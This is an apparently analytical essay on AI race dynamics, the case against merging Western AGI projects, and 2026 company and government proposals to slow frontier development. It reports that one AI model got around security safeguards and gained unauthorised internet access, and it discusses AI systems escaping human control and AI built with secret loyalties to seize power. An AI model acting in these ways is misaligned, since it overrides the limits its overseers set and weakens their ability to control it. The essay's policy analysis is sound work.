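Finally, Armstrong and colleagues leave no time for regulation or for learning from accidents, because the only test comes at the end. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead divides the race into many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback. Small risks in each round can outweigh a large advantage in speed. For example, if a careful developer needs 60 rounds and a careless one needs 40, but the careless one has a 2% chance in each round of an accident or a penalty that ends its project, it has only a 45% chance of finishing.

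Real developers sometimes react to accidents. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Dario Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face among his reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. Such reactions help only if the early accidents are small enough to survive.

### The case against a single project

Governments could merge competing AGI projects to try to reduce the dangers of competition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

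A single project could become much more powerful than any of today's companies. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would face no commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world might have much weaker AI than the project. It would also be closer to the US government, which would make the two less able to check each other. Forethought worries that a small group could build AI systems with a secret loyalty to themselves and use them to seize permanent control.

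The designers of a single project could build in safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly could later drop those safeguards without risking the loss of customers to a competitor.

A single Western project may also improve safety less than it appears to. Teams within one project can still race each other. Competition can improve safety when companies look for faults in each other's systems or publish safety research to appear more responsible. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target. If it relied on a flawed safety technique, no other Western developer would be using a different one.

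Combining Western AI efforts into a single project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, giving the United States more time to slow down at the critical moment. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the project down.

Some supporters of centralisation would count that slowness as an advantage because it would give safety researchers more time. Others argue that each project is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of five projects independently had a 10% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. That figure is too high if the projects share a method and therefore most of their flaws. In the extreme case, where either all five fail or none does, the chance is 10%, the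 same as for a single project. This argument for merging projects is therefore strongest when their methods differ.

People who think loss of control is likely have more reason to accept a concentration of power. Suppose that centralising AI development would cut the chance of losing control by a fifth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the chance of losing control is 10%, centralising prevents only two points of risk, less than it adds, but at 40% it prevents eight. Forethought puts the chance of losing control below 10% and says that a higher estimate could change its conclusion. It also admits that good security might be possible for one project but not for several, and that regulation might fail to restrain competing companies.

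There are compromises between one project and many. A central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. Forethought thinks the choice between one project and many matters less than how well either is run. This seems right, since an unaccountable monopoly and an unregulated race are both plausible, and each looks worse than a well-run version of the other.

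### The companies try to slow down

In 2026 several companies began asking for rules that would slow them all down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that many people in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk going first.

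Some companies did make limited pauses. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused more training and evaluation in September, after a model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The company said this pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

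On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Sam Altman accepted the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Elon Musk also agreed, but Outlook India reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses internally.

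Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Governments were harder to persuade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Even so, according to Axios, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Talking about incidents is much easier than agreeing to slow down, but it could build some of the trust that an agreement would need.

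On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. By the end of November there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and was moving more than 100 others, but smaller research projects continued.

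Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his other proposals: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and stricter safety standards for more capable models. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that didn't meet those standards.

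On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They wanted to restrict how far AI could surpass human intelligence and make developers prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

A waiting period for everyone could work as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. A company that waits alone falls behind, but none does if all companies wait 90 days. The rule must cover every serious competitor, though, and Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

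David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. He argued that the fixed costs of complying wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. But Amodei's rules are meant for companies with models at or near the frontier, so many of those small models would probably be exempt. In September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition was dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

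Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when the work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November. Competitors kept releasing models too. Google launched four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The pauses show that companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but not that they can slow the whole field.

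### How long is the lead?

A country can slow down alone only as long as its lead lasts. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. If American companies were six months ahead of China, two 90-day delays would use up their whole lead, assuming Chinese developers kept the same pace.

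Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is. The United States might manage alone if the problem takes six more months to solve, but not if it takes ten years.

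*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. That is plausible if their leaders fear losing control of AI more than losing to a rival. Neither Trump's response nor the Global Times's suggests that they do yet.

Open-weight models make every lead less secure. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run them, and nobody can recall the copies. In September 2026, Xiaomi said its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, on which Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 58. This gap can't be converted directly into months, but if open-weight models were four months behind, waiting 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of the leaders' advantage.

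The same lag gives people some warning. If a closed model finds a new way to attack computers, its developer may have a few months to help others fix the weakness before a downloadable model can exploit it. Merging the Western companies wouldn't remove the lag or make it permanent, because the merged project would still have followers, including developers in China and anyone who adapted a published model.

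If the leading projects slowed down, their followers might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' products and research. Nobody knows how much of the followers' progress depends on this, so the calculations above may overstate how quickly a pause would use up a lead.

### Does a shared method help rivals agree?

A slowdown is easier for inspectors to check when developers use the same method. Leading language models all need long training runs on large numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could look for the same buildings, hardware and electricity use in every country. A limit on computing power would also have roughly the same effect on each developer.

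Developers could report their progress in the same units, too. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November showing how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved, and proposed using this measure to control the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Countries could agree on how far this number may fall each year.

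A fair comparison would require every developer to use the same test text, split it into words or pieces of words the same way, and keep it out of the training data. Perplexity measured after pretraining also doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which have been important recently. A system that learned from experience instead of text might have no comparable score. An agreement based on perplexity could therefore push developers towards methods the agreement doesn't cover.

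Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, then after two years a developer could use the permitted amount to do what once took almost eight times as much. Inspectors would have to lower the limit regularly. If someone found a method that needed only a few ordinary chips, the limit would be almost useless.

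A shared method also helps rivals catch up, since they can copy what already works. In Armstrong and colleagues' model this is dangerous, because a leader with a smaller lead takes more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later analysis of technology races between states, finds another danger in catching up, because when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

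Once countries have an agreement, though, the ability to catch up quickly could help preserve it. A country that secretly broke the limits might gain only a few months before the others noticed and followed, which may not be worth the loss of trust. This deterrent would fail if a few months were enough to build a lead that nobody else could close. That could happen if AI can build its own successor without human help, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible.
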